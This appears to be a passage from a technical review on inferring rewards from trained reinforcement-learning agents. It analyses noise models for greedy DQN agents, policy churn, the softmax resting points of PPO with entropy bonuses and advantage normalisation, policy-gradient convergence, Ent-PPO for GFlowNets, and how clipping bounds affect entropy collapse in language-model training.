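When ε is zero, the agent always takes the argmax. If every recorded action is the best one under a candidate reward, raising β always makes the record more probable, so the best-fitting β is infinite. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm, which adjusts β by gradient ascent, approaches the correct score in this case but never reaches it. Any finite β reported for such an agent comes from the prior or from the point where the optimiser stopped. The data provide only a lower bound on β. For example, after 100 correct choices with a gap of 0.1, every β above 35 gives the record a probability of at least 5%.

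With an infinite β, a single mistake rules out the true reward, so the observer will usually infer a reward that makes the network's mistakes optimal.

Ties cause a different problem. If two actions are equally good, the agent's choice between them carries no information about the reward, but an argmax agent still chooses one consistently because of a tiny difference in the learned values or the order of the actions in the program. Suppose the agent turns left on all five visits to a state where left and right are tied. An epsilon-greedy model with ε = 0.1 that breaks ties at random gives these choices a probability of 1/32 under the true reward and 0.77 under a reward that favours left. An observer using this model would therefore find the choices about 25 times as probable under the wrong reward as under the true one.

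Such ties are common. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) lists typical cases in the environments researchers use: actions that do nothing (such as moving while falling), several actions with the same effect, and routes that differ only in order, such as up then left or left then up.

The network's own errors, by contrast, depend on the action gap. If every learned Q-value is within e of the true one, the agent can pick the wrong action only where the gap is below 2e. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent will then prefer the wrong action in about 24% of two-action states with a gap of 0.1, and in practically none with a gap of 10. Thurstone's theory of human error predicts the same pattern, except that its noise is drawn once per choice instead of once per state.

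An observer who sees each state only once could find that a softmax describes a deterministic agent quite well. But if the agent returned to a state where it had made a mistake, it would make the same mistake again, whereas an agent that sampled from a softmax might choose differently.

### How quickly the greedy action changes

Those errors stay fixed only while the network is unchanged. During training, the greedy action changes often, which Schaul and colleagues call policy churn. They measured it in two agents, DoubleDQN (a variant of DQN) and R2D2, on 15 Atari games. A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

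Churn continues after the agent stops improving. Late in training, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal. Over the ten million updates of a typical DQN run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

Small action gaps partly explain churn. Advantage learning, a variant of Q-learning that lowers the values of inferior actions, widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn. Duplicate actions explain much less. Giving the agents the full set of Atari buttons, many of which do the same thing in a given game, barely affected churn, and most changes were not between equivalent actions. Replacing the deep network with a linear one greatly reduced churn. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn requires both a noisy learning process and a network in which each update affects every state.

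Churn also makes an agent explore. In many games, DoubleDQN performed about as well when ε was set to 0 after an initial period of ordinary exploration as it did with ε = 0.01. When the agent with ε = 0 also acted with an old copy of the network, updated only every 120,000 frames, its performance collapsed in most of them. Schaul and colleagues expect exploration through churn to favour nearly optimal actions, whereas epsilon-greedy exploration chooses uniformly at random from all actions.

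If they are right, a record from training mixes mistakes from churn, which occur mostly at small gaps, with mistakes from ε, which occur at every gap. Many updates usually separate two visits to the same state, so mistakes from churn may also look roughly independent, as a softmax assumes. But the experiments showed only that larger gaps go with less churn, and nobody in this work tested whether the chance of a switch falls exponentially with the gap.

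Later work shows that the amount of churn depends heavily on the training method. Tang and Berseth trained DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and found that the greedy action drifted further from its earlier choice as updates accumulated. Their remedy, called CHAIN, adds a penalty to the loss:

average of (Q_new(s, a) − Q_old(s, a))²

The average covers a separate batch of states and actions, so the penalty discourages changes to values the current update isn't meant to correct. CHAIN substantially reduced the change in Q-values and the drift in greedy actions, and improved the agents' scores across the MinAtar games.

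Reducing churn can help even though churn aids exploration, because DQN's usual training produces much more churn than exploration requires. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent kept most of churn's benefit to exploration when it refreshed the network it acted with only about once every 1,000 updates.

This affects reward inference because two agents with the same reward can make different numbers of mistakes if one of them had an extra term in its loss. The choice of snapshot also matters, since two snapshots taken one update apart may have different greedy actions in 5–10% of states. If an observer has several neighbouring snapshots and the greedy action in a state keeps changing between them, the learned gap is probably small, and it is safer to treat the actions as tied.

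### Better noise models for greedy agents

The simplest remedy is to use the agent's actual exploration rule as the likelihood. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this in order to judge whether a moving object is pursuing a goal. Let A* be the set of best actions in a state under a candidate reward. Their likelihood is

P(a | s) = (1 − ε)/|A*| if a is in A*, and ε/(|A| − |A*|) otherwise

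Tied actions share the probability equally. Here ε is the chance of taking a suboptimal action, whereas DQN's ε is the chance of exploring by picking an action at random, so DQN's ε = 0.1 with two actions corresponds to 0.05 here. The formula needs an exception for states where all actions are tied, because its probabilities there add up to only 1 − ε.

The observer doesn't need to know ε. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, averaging over them gives an exact formula. With two actions and no ties, a record of T steps that contains k best actions has probability

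1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Suppose the agent from the two-state example visits each state 20 times and makes one mistake in each. Then T = 40, k = 38, and the probability is 1/(41 × 780), or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Under the best-fitting softmax with the same true reward, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 1,300 times smaller.

When there are two actions, the uniform prior on ε includes agents that nearly always choose the worse action, so a reward and its exact opposite get the same likelihood. Restricting ε to values below one half fixes this.

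Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths in a gridworld with four coloured balloons as possible goals. They compared the epsilon-greedy model with a "device" model, in which the object reacts by a fixed rule to its last move and the square in front of it. One path took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The epsilon-greedy model still predicted it better, with a log-likelihood of −72 compared with −84 for the device model. For an object running in circles, the device model predicted the path better, with a log-likelihood of −18 compared with −37 for the epsilon-greedy model.

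Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a single fixed goal, the epsilon-greedy model had a log-likelihood of −92, well below the device model's −64. Allowing the goal to change along the way raised it to −30. Apparent mistakes can therefore come from a change of goal as well as from exploration. The experimenters made up these paths, so the results show that the likelihood gives sensible answers but not that it fits trained agents.

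A pure epsilon-greedy likelihood has the opposite weakness to a softmax. It treats a wrong choice between nearly equal actions as just as unlikely as driving off a ledge, so it handles the network's small errors poorly. An observer can combine the two models in a mixture:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) × softmax(βQ*) + ε/|A|

The softmax part accounts for mistakes at small gaps, and the uniform part accounts for rare mistakes at large ones. With β = 20 and ε = 0.1, the mixture predicts 84% correct choices at a gap of 0.1 and 95% at a gap of 10. With two actions, each has a probability of at least 0.05, so one bad move can't rule out the true reward. An observer can check the mixture's fit by plotting log-odds against action gaps, where the predicted curve rises at first and then levels off at 2.94.

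The mixture adds a parameter, and separating ε from β requires data with mistakes at both small and large gaps. The mixture still treats each visit as independent, so it doesn't account for repeated mistakes.

An observer with access to the Q-network can read the Q-values directly, without a noise model. An epsilon-greedy agent's action probabilities reveal only ε and which action has the highest Q-value, but the network's outputs also give the estimated differences in value between actions. For DQN, these outputs are in units of reward, so no β is needed. Subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from a Q-value gives an estimate of the reward.

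The estimated reward is only as accurate as the network's Q-values. If each Q-value is off by at most e, the estimate can be off by as much as (1 + γ)e. For the delivery robot, with γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the estimated reward for turning right could be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.19 when the true reward is zero. Errors may be much larger for actions that the agent rarely tried. Churn is also a problem, because if one update can reverse the order of two Q-values, the gap between them is not a reliable measure of a preference.

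These outputs also reflect the reward used in training, which may differ from the one the designer had in mind. For instance, Schaul and colleagues trained their DoubleDQN agents on rewards clipped to a limited range, but trained their R2D2 agents on unclipped rewards. The rewards recovered from one of those DoubleDQN networks would therefore be the clipped ones, not the game's score.

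## What PPO optimises and how that differs from soft-optimality

Unlike a DQN agent, a PPO agent has a policy network that outputs action probabilities directly, usually through a softmax over scores. How closely the scores follow the Q-values depends on the entropy bonus, how the advantages are scaled, and when training stops.

### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe training as a repeated cycle:

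1. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps with its current policy, π_old.
2. For each action taken, the algorithm estimates the advantage A, which is how much more return followed than a value network had predicted for that state.
3. The algorithm makes several passes over this batch of data, called epochs, and changes the policy to increase the objective.
4. The new policy becomes π_old, and the agent collects a new batch.

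The objective is the average over the batch of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A)

where ρ is the ratio π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) and clip keeps ρ between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. A typical δ is 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.6, and going further gains nothing. If the advantage was negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.4.

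Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy but does not limit the policy itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. The probability can still pass 0.6 because updates for other states change the same network. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with δ = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping also affects how quickly the policy loses entropy, which the next section covers.

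The clipped objective does not reward randomness. In any one state, the policy's expected return is Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the ordinary Q-value under the agent's policy. Moving probability from a worse action to a better one always raises this sum, so the optimum puts all the probability on the best action unless there is a tie, which corresponds to an infinite β. The robot experiments used this objective without an entropy bonus, so any randomness left in those policies came from the initial policy and how far training had progressed.

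### What the entropy bonus adds

Designers often add an entropy bonus to the objective, equal to α times the policy's entropy in the visited states. The result resembles the soft-optimal objective, but the bonus rewards entropy only in the current state and ignores how an action affects entropy later. Schulman and colleagues, in their work on soft Q-learning, compare the entropy term to a penalty for mental effort. The usual bonus penalises the effort of the current choice but ignores the effort that the choice will require later.

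O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, worked out where training with such a bonus comes to rest. They assume that the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, that the algorithm knows the exact Q-values, and that the agent visits every state. Setting the gradient to zero then gives

π(a|s) = exp(A^π(s, a)/α − H(s))

where A^π is the advantage under the agent's own policy and H(s) is the policy's entropy in that state. The advantage is Q^π minus a number that is the same for every action, so the policy is a softmax over its own ordinary Q-values, with β = 1/α. PPO shares this resting point in the idealised case, because clipping has no effect to first order when the new policy equals the old one.

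This gives a third softmax model. Unlike Q*, the idealised PPO agent's Q-values account for the mistakes it will make later. They also leave out the bonus for later entropy that soft Q-values include.

For the delivery robot with α = 1, turning right is worth 1.59 once its mistakes in the corridor count, so it turns right with probability 0.64. In the four-exits example, the exits behind B are all worth 0.8, so choosing among them at random loses nothing and the PPO agent matches the Boltzmann-rational one. The models separate if room B instead has one exit worth 1.2 and three worth 0:

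| α = 1 | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal | Idealised PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot turns right | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Agent chooses A, four exits worth 0.8 behind B | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Agent chooses A, one exit worth 1.2 and three worth 0 behind B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

In the last row, only the PPO agent prefers A. It takes the good exit behind B only about half the time, so room B is worth 0.63 to it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the best exit behind B is worth 0.63, about half its true value.

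Unlike the other two models, the third has an equation that can have more than one solution. Suppose a robot can keep working for a reward of 0.2 per step or quit for nothing, with γ = 0.99 and α = 1. Working forever is worth 20. A robot that continues 63% of the time will probably quit soon, so continuing is worth only 0.2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.63) = 0.53. A softmax over 0.53 for continuing and 0 for quitting gives 63% again, so this policy is a solution. Almost always continuing is also a solution, because continuing is then worth about 20. Training with exact gradients leads to the first policy if the robot starts with a 50% chance of continuing, and to the second if it starts at 95%. The soft Bellman equation has one solution here, in which the robot practically always continues. The 63% solution disappears at α = 0.1, so the problem arises only if the bonus is large compared with the reward.

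An observer who assumed this model would therefore need to know both α and which solution training had reached. If the observer can estimate that solution, the agent's policy π, from behaviour, they can compute Q^π for any candidate reward by ordinary policy evaluation, without searching for an optimal policy.

With a neural network, the formula holds only approximately. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the point where training settles then resembles a regression of α log π on the Q-values. Training stops when no small change to the network's weights can reduce the remaining error. The regression gives more weight to states and actions that occur often, so the softmax should fit worst for the actions the agent rarely takes.

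### A temperature that depends on the batch

Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages. *Beyond Softmax* (2025), for example, normalises them in each mini-batch, which usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the resting point. Dividing by σ makes the entropy bonus σ times as large relative to the reward, so the effective entropy weight is ασ and β = 1/(ασ). With α = 0.01, a batch with σ = 5 gives β = 20, and a batch with σ = 0.5 gives β = 200. β is the same for all states in a batch, but it drifts as the advantages change during training.

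Doubling every reward also doubles σ, so the policy stays the same. Its randomness therefore gives no information about the reward's overall scale, as with a SAC agent whose α adjusts automatically.

The drift can also feed on itself. Consider a single state with two actions, an action gap of Δ, no noise in the rewards, and a probability p of choosing the better action. The advantages then have a standard deviation of Δ√(p(1 − p)), so at a resting point the log-odds L must satisfy

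L √(p(1 − p)) = 1/α

The left side never exceeds 0.66, so the policy has no resting point for any α below about 1.5. As the policy becomes more certain, the advantages in the batch shrink, but dividing by σ magnifies them again, which makes the policy more certain still. With a typical α of 0.01, the bonus is too small to stop this.

Noise in the returns eventually stops β from rising, because σ can't fall below the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 2 and α = 0.01, β levels off near 50. The noise in the environment then sets the agent's temperature, so two agents with the same action gaps and the same α can differ in β because one environment is noisier.

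### Stopping before the optimum

A policy that has not finished training is random even without an entropy bonus. Its action distribution depends on the update rule, and for one kind of update it is exactly a softmax.

The natural policy gradient adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. Schulman and colleagues describe its update as a regression in which each action's log-probability moves by the step size η times the action's advantage. In a bandit, a task with a single state, the advantage is the reward r(a) minus an average that is the same for every action. After T updates, the policy is therefore

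π_T(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp(ηT r(a))

If training starts from a uniform policy π_0, the resulting policy is exactly Boltzmann-rational with β = ηT. For a fixed η, β measures only how long training has lasted, so an agent with a β of 10 has trained for twice as long as one with a β of 5.

The match is no longer exact in tasks with several steps, because the advantages change as the policy improves. The log-probabilities depend on the sum of the advantages from every earlier policy. If the delivery robot starts at 50/50, turning right is at first worth only 0.9, since the robot would stop in the corridor half the time, so the first updates favour the dock. By ηT = 1 the robot turns right 57% of the time, compared with 69% in the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. Its corridor choices match that model exactly.

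The ordinary policy gradient follows a different path. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write its update in a bandit with one parameter θ(a) per action as

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η π(a) (r(a) − average reward)

The factor π(a) appears because an agent learns about an action only by taking it, so updates for rare actions are small even if the actions are good.

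Suppose three arms have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.82. With η = 1, the steps are:

| Arm | Reward | Probability | Reward minus average | Parameter step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.064 |
| Third | 0 | 0.1 | −0.82 | −0.082 |

The second-best arm gains more than the best one and pulls further ahead. In a numerical solution with small steps, the best arm's probability first falls to just under 0.08, and it overtakes the second arm's only when ηT reaches roughly 160. With the natural gradient, the two arms become equally likely at ηT = log 8 / 0.1 ≈ 21.

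At ηT = 30, this agent's log-odds for the first arm over the second are −2.5, although the first arm's reward is higher by 0.1. The changes from the starting policy do not match the reward differences either. The log-odds of the first arm over the second have fallen by 0.4, while those of the second over the third have risen by 1.7. Under the natural gradient, each change would be 30 times the difference in reward between the two arms.

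For three arms, Mei and colleagues prove that the best arm's probability can only rise once its ratio to the worst arm's probability reaches

(r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from best to worst. The threshold is 4.5 in the example above, and it grows as the two best arms become more similar. The starting policy also matters. In an example from the paper with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, one policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 on the three arms, and the other starts with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Although these starts are close together, the policies then behave quite differently, and the first, which starts with more probability on the best arm, converges quickly.

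Such an agent can also appear fully trained before it is. In another of their examples, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and the best arm has a tiny probability. If that probability is 0.002, the policy's expected reward is almost 1 below the best reward, but the gradient's length is below 0.003. A designer who stops training when the policy stops changing could stop here, and the agent's behaviour would suggest that the best arm is worth less than the others.

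Even from a fair start, the ordinary gradient doesn't produce a softmax with one β. Take two bandit states that an agent visits equally often, one with an action gap of 0.1 and the other with a gap of 10. Both policies start at 50/50 and train with small steps until ηT = 10:

| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, natural gradient | 1.0 | 100 |
| β fitted to this state | 10 | 10 |
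| Log-odds, ordinary gradient | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| β fitted to this state | 4.9 | 0.52 |

With the ordinary gradient, the steps shrink as the probability of the better action approaches 1. Late in training the log-odds are close to log(2ΔηT), so doubling the action gap adds only 0.69 to them. The curve of log-odds against action gap therefore flattens at large gaps, much as it does for an agent with a minimum rate of exploration, but it never becomes completely flat and it keeps rising with more training. Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, so this kind of randomness lasts a long time.

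An entropy term in the objective shortens this phase. Mei and colleagues show that, with exact gradients, the policy converges exponentially fast to the softmax policy that maximises this objective, although the rate still depends on the problem and the starting policy.

PPO's first gradient on each batch is an ordinary policy gradient, so the three-arm pattern is the more relevant of the two. It is a guide to the direction of the errors but doesn't give their exact values, because PPO uses sampled advantages and a network that shares weights among states.

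### Making PPO sample from a known softmax

A modified version of PPO can have a soft-optimal policy as its optimum. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev et al., 2026) adapts PPO in this way for GFlowNets, which are samplers meant to produce each object x with probability proportional to R(x). The 2021 paper that introduced GFlowNets had reported negative results with PPO.

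According to Zykova-Myzina and colleagues, that attempt lacked intermediate rewards and an entropy term. The agent received log R(x) for the finished object, but not the log backward probabilities at each step that Tiapkin and colleagues use to correct for objects with many paths. Without either, the best policy always builds the object with the highest R(x), which fits the collapse onto a few objects that the 2021 paper reported.

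Their version, Ent-PPO, adds both and one further term. With α = 1, a soft policy improvement step chooses the action probabilities p that maximise expected soft Q-value plus entropy. PPO works with advantages instead, and the soft advantage of an action is

A_soft(s, a) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s) − log π_old(a|s)

where both values are those of the old policy. Substituting this into the quantity to be maximised gives, apart from a constant,

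E_p[A_soft] − KL(p ‖ π_old)

The soft advantages contain −log π_old, which rewards actions that were rare under the old policy. PPO computes its advantages once per batch and reuses them in every epoch, so without the KL term, an action would keep earning this reward after the new policy had made it common. The KL term corrects this by replacing the old policy's entropy with the new policy's. In effect, Ent-PPO is PPO with an entropy bonus whose weight is fixed at 1, and with entropy from later steps included in the values.

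Zykova-Myzina and colleagues use a one-step example to show what happens without the KL term. In it, 1,000 objects have rewards between 1 and 1.01, and the old policy is uniform. The uniform policy is nearly optimal, with an objective of at least log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Maximising the expected soft advantage alone produces a policy that always picks the best object, and its objective is at most 0.01. With the KL term, the same step produces exactly the target distribution.

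Omitting the KL term also matters once the policy is soft-optimal. All the soft advantages are then zero, so without that term every policy scores the same and nothing keeps the agent at the optimum. Noise in each batch of advantage estimates can move the policy as far as clipping allows.

The experiments support this analysis. On three tasks small enough for an exact check, Zykova-Myzina and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the agent's distribution over finished objects and the target (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap). "Naive PPO" in these tests has the correct step rewards and soft advantages and lacks only the KL term:

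| Task | Possible objects | Effect of removing the KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Hypergrid, a four-dimensional grid | 160,000 | Slightly slower start at 4 epochs; clearly higher final error at 16 and 32 |
| TFBind8, DNA sequences of length 8 | 65,536 | Little at 4 epochs; higher final error at 16 and 32 |
| String QM9, small molecules | 161,051 | Little at 4 epochs; higher final error at 16 and 32 |

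The size of the effect is hard to state because the paper plots these distances as curves over three random seeds and doesn't list final values. The effect depends on the number of epochs, as the derivation predicts, because the missing term is negligible while the new policy is still close to the old one. Clipping was still necessary, since training on Hypergrid without it was unstable at 8 epochs and failed at 16 and 32.

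The numerical results come from a much larger task, the Ising model from physics. An object is a 16 × 16 grid of spins that each point up or down, and grids in which neighbours agree are more probable. The agent fills the grid in 32 steps. There are too many grids to compare distributions directly, so the paper reports a lower and an upper bound on log Z, where Z is the sum of R(x) over all grids. A higher inverse temperature in the table makes the target more sharply peaked:

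| Target's inverse temperature | Epochs | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap in nats | Correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4407 | 1 | 238.36 | 239.00 | 0.64 | 0.030 |
| 0.4407 | 2 | 238.48 | 238.83 | 0.35 | 0.014 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 310.46 | 310.55 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 310.47 | 310.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The gap between the bounds directly tests soft-optimality. The lower bound equals log Z minus the KL divergence from the agent's distribution over whole paths to the soft-optimal one, so that divergence can't exceed the gap. With two epochs and the first target, the divergence is at most 0.35 nats over 32 decisions, or about 0.01 nats per decision. This is stronger evidence than the grid experiments of Tiapkin and colleagues provide, because it covers the route the agent takes as well as the object it finishes. But the upper bound relies on approximate samples from the target,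 and the designers made the task easier at first by raising the inverse temperature gradually over the first 40,000 of 50,000 iterations.

A match this close isn't guaranteed. TRPO, the more complicated method that PPO was designed to simplify, left a gap of 6.7 nats on the first target, even with agents trained on the same sampling problem. More epochs also didn't improve every measure of Ent-PPO. On the first target, the error in the average direction of the spins rose from 0.029 with one epoch to 0.052 with two, though results varied widely between seeds.

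## How policy entropy falls in PPO training and what clipping does

The entropy of a PPO agent's policy usually falls during training. In language models it can fall almost to zero within a few hundred updates, which researchers call entropy collapse. A collapsed policy takes nearly the same action on every visit to a state, so an observer who fits a softmax to it will estimate a high β, whether or not the action is good.

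### Why entropy falls

Take a single state and a policy that is a softmax over one score θ(a) per action. If an update changes the scores by a small amount Δθ, the entropy H changes by

ΔH ≈ −Σ_a π(a) (log π(a) + H) Δθ(a) = −Cov(log π, Δθ)

where Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the policy. The second equality holds because the average of log π(a) is −H. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combine this with the update rule. The natural policy gradient moves each score by the step size η times the action's advantage A, so

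ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

The ordinary policy gradient uses πA in place of A. Under either rule, entropy tends to fall when the likely actions also have high advantages, because making a likely action more likely concentrates the policy, while making a rare action more likely spreads it out.

Suppose an agent picks one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, so its entropy is 0.500. If the common action is worth 1 and the rare one 0, their advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, and the covariance is 0.22. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts a fall of 0.022, and the exact new entropy is 0.478. If the values are swapped, entropy rises by 0.022 instead. With further updates, it keeps rising until the two actions are equally likely, then falls as the probability of the better one approaches 1.

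Entropy can also fall while the best action is still rare. In the three-arm example from the previous section, the arms are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Under the natural gradient, the increase in the best arm's probability adds 0.03η to the entropy. The increase in the second arm's probability removes 0.03η, and the decrease in the worst arm's probability removes 0.14η. Entropy therefore falls mainly because the worst arm becomes less likely, before the policy has learned to prefer the best arm to the second-best.

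### How fast language models collapse

Most measurements of this effect come from language models trained on mathematics or programming. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward depends on whether the final answer passes an automated check. A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO. It samples several answers to each prompt and sets each answer's advantage to its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

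Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%. An estimate of β for such a model early in training therefore depends heavily on which snapshot is used.

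They also found that the validation score R followed the entropy closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a root-mean-square error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. If the curve holds down to zero entropy, the score can't exceed its value there, b − a.

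That is a good forecast, but it doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to improve, since entropy and performance both change with training time. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relation across different training runs, with runs that had more entropy over the whole of training reaching higher test accuracy.

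Designers can also control entropy directly during training. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) discard answers with positive advantages when entropy is below a target, and answers with negative advantages when it is above. They report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and that training kept improving for up to four times as long before it levelled off. Their best schedule started with high entropy and lowered it slightly in a straight line. Because the designer's schedule sets the agent's average randomness, that average is weak evidence of the strength of its reward.

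The covariance is consistently positive because a pretrained model already tends to favour correct answers, and training reinforces that tendency. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base was always more confident, on average, in the answers that earned positive advantages than in the others. Entropy therefore falls even though GRPO's advantages average zero within each group. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance directly in Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as one action. It stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled the rate at which entropy fell.

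### What the two bounds do

PPO's clipping range can have separate lower and upper bounds, at 1 − δ_low and 1 + δ_high times an action's old probability. The upper bound restrains increases in the probability of rare actions but not of the most common ones. With both δs set to 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a probability of 0.01 above 0.012 before the next batch. An action with a probability above about 0.83 can never reach its upper bound, which would be more than 1.

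Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, work out four cases, in which an action is rare roughly if −log π(a) exceeds the entropy. Their training runs, which varied the clipping for tokens with probabilities above 0.7 or below 0.3, agreed with the signs:

| Advantage | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Entropy falls, and the upper bound seldom applies | Entropy rises until the upper bound stops the update |
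| Negative | Entropy rises, and the lower bound seldom applies | Entropy falls until the lower bound stops the update |

The upper bound therefore mostly blocks updates that would raise entropy, and the lower bound mostly blocks updates that would lower it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for policies in which one action has nearly all the probability. They consider the policy one small step after the batch was collected. If that step came from a sample of the dominant action, as is by far most likely, that action stays inside both bounds, so any clipped action must be rare.

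The assumption of a dominant action suits language models. Before Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on a set of school mathematics problems, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 in 63% of the states the model visited.

Park and colleagues then measured each bound's effect separately. They made four copies of Qwen2.5-3B after one update and gave each the same second update, varying only the clipping. The upper bound lowered the average entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower bound raised it by about 0.0006. These changes are tiny because they come from a single update, but the upper bound had more than twice the effect at that point in training.

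DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, raises δ_high to 0.28 and leaves δ_low, which limits how far probabilities can fall, at 0.2. If a good action's probability rose exactly to its upper bound in every batch, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 with δ_high at 0.2, and 16 with DAPO's setting. DAPO therefore keeps more of the updates that raise entropy, which slows the overall fall in entropy.

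Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked this explanation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. With DAPO's bounds, the tokens clipped at the upper bound would mostly have raised entropy, and those clipped at the lower bound would mostly have lowered it.

Park and colleagues tested the effect of removing each clipping bound when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On four mathematics benchmarks, they measured how often at least one of 32 sampled answers was correct. The average was 53.5% with both bounds at 0.2, 58.5% without the upper bound and 50.2% without the lower one. Removing the upper bound hardly changed the average share of correct answers (38.0% and 38.2%), so the extra successes came from more varied attempts. The sizes of the differences in the first measure are uncertain because its standard deviations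 across three runs were 2.6 to 4.7 points.

### How much a bound on entropy guarantees

Petrenko and colleagues emphasise the protective side of clipping. They prove that if every action's probability stays inside the clipping range, then

(1 − δ_low) H_old ≤ H_new ≤ (1 + δ_high) H_old

If δ_low is 0.2 and no action has lost more than a fifth of its probability, the new policy is a mixture of 80% of the old policy and 20% of some other distribution. A mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its parts' entropies, and the other distribution's entropy can't be negative, so the new policy keeps at least 80% of the old policy's entropy.

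The condition is strong, because clipping doesn't keep the probabilities inside the range. Even if the condition holds, the bound applies to only one batch at a time. With a 20% loss in each batch, a policy's entropy could fall from 0.25 to below 0.01 in 15 batches without violating the bound.

Petrenko and colleagues use the same bound to explain DAPO, arguing that it allows larger increases in entropy than decreases. But a limit on how far entropy can move doesn't determine the direction. The explanation based on rare and common actions is more convincing because it identifies which updates the bounds remove.

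They also found that rounding can change the effective bounds. Many training programs store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. Rounding in this format makes the computed probability ratios too high on average. Actions whose probability is rising then reach the upper bound too early, and actions whose probability is falling reach the lower bound too late. This is the opposite of DAPO's adjustment, and it speeds up the loss of entropy. Two agents with the same reward and nominal settings could therefore have different apparent values of β if their programs round differently.

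### Why the studies disagree about clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, present clipping as a cause of entropy collapse. They study training in which a coin flip decides whether an answer earns a reward. The advantage is then unrelated to the answer's probability, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy, but entropy fell in their experiments. They attribute the difference to clipping and higher-order terms, both of which the formula leaves out.

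Park and colleagues' results fit this and explain when it happens. Their version of the formula adds the contributions of the reward and of each bound. With random rewards, the reward's contribution averages zero, so whether entropy rises or falls depends on the bounds. When both are 0.2, the upper bound has the larger effect and entropy falls. Without the upper bound, entropy rose in a model trained on random rewards but fell with real rewards, because the reward's contribution was larger.

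Entropy can collapse without clipping. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO, which made eight updates per batch, with a strictly on-policy version that made only one. In the on-policy version, the probability ratio between the new and old policies is still 1 when each update is computed, so it is never clipped. In both versions, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and ended near zero.

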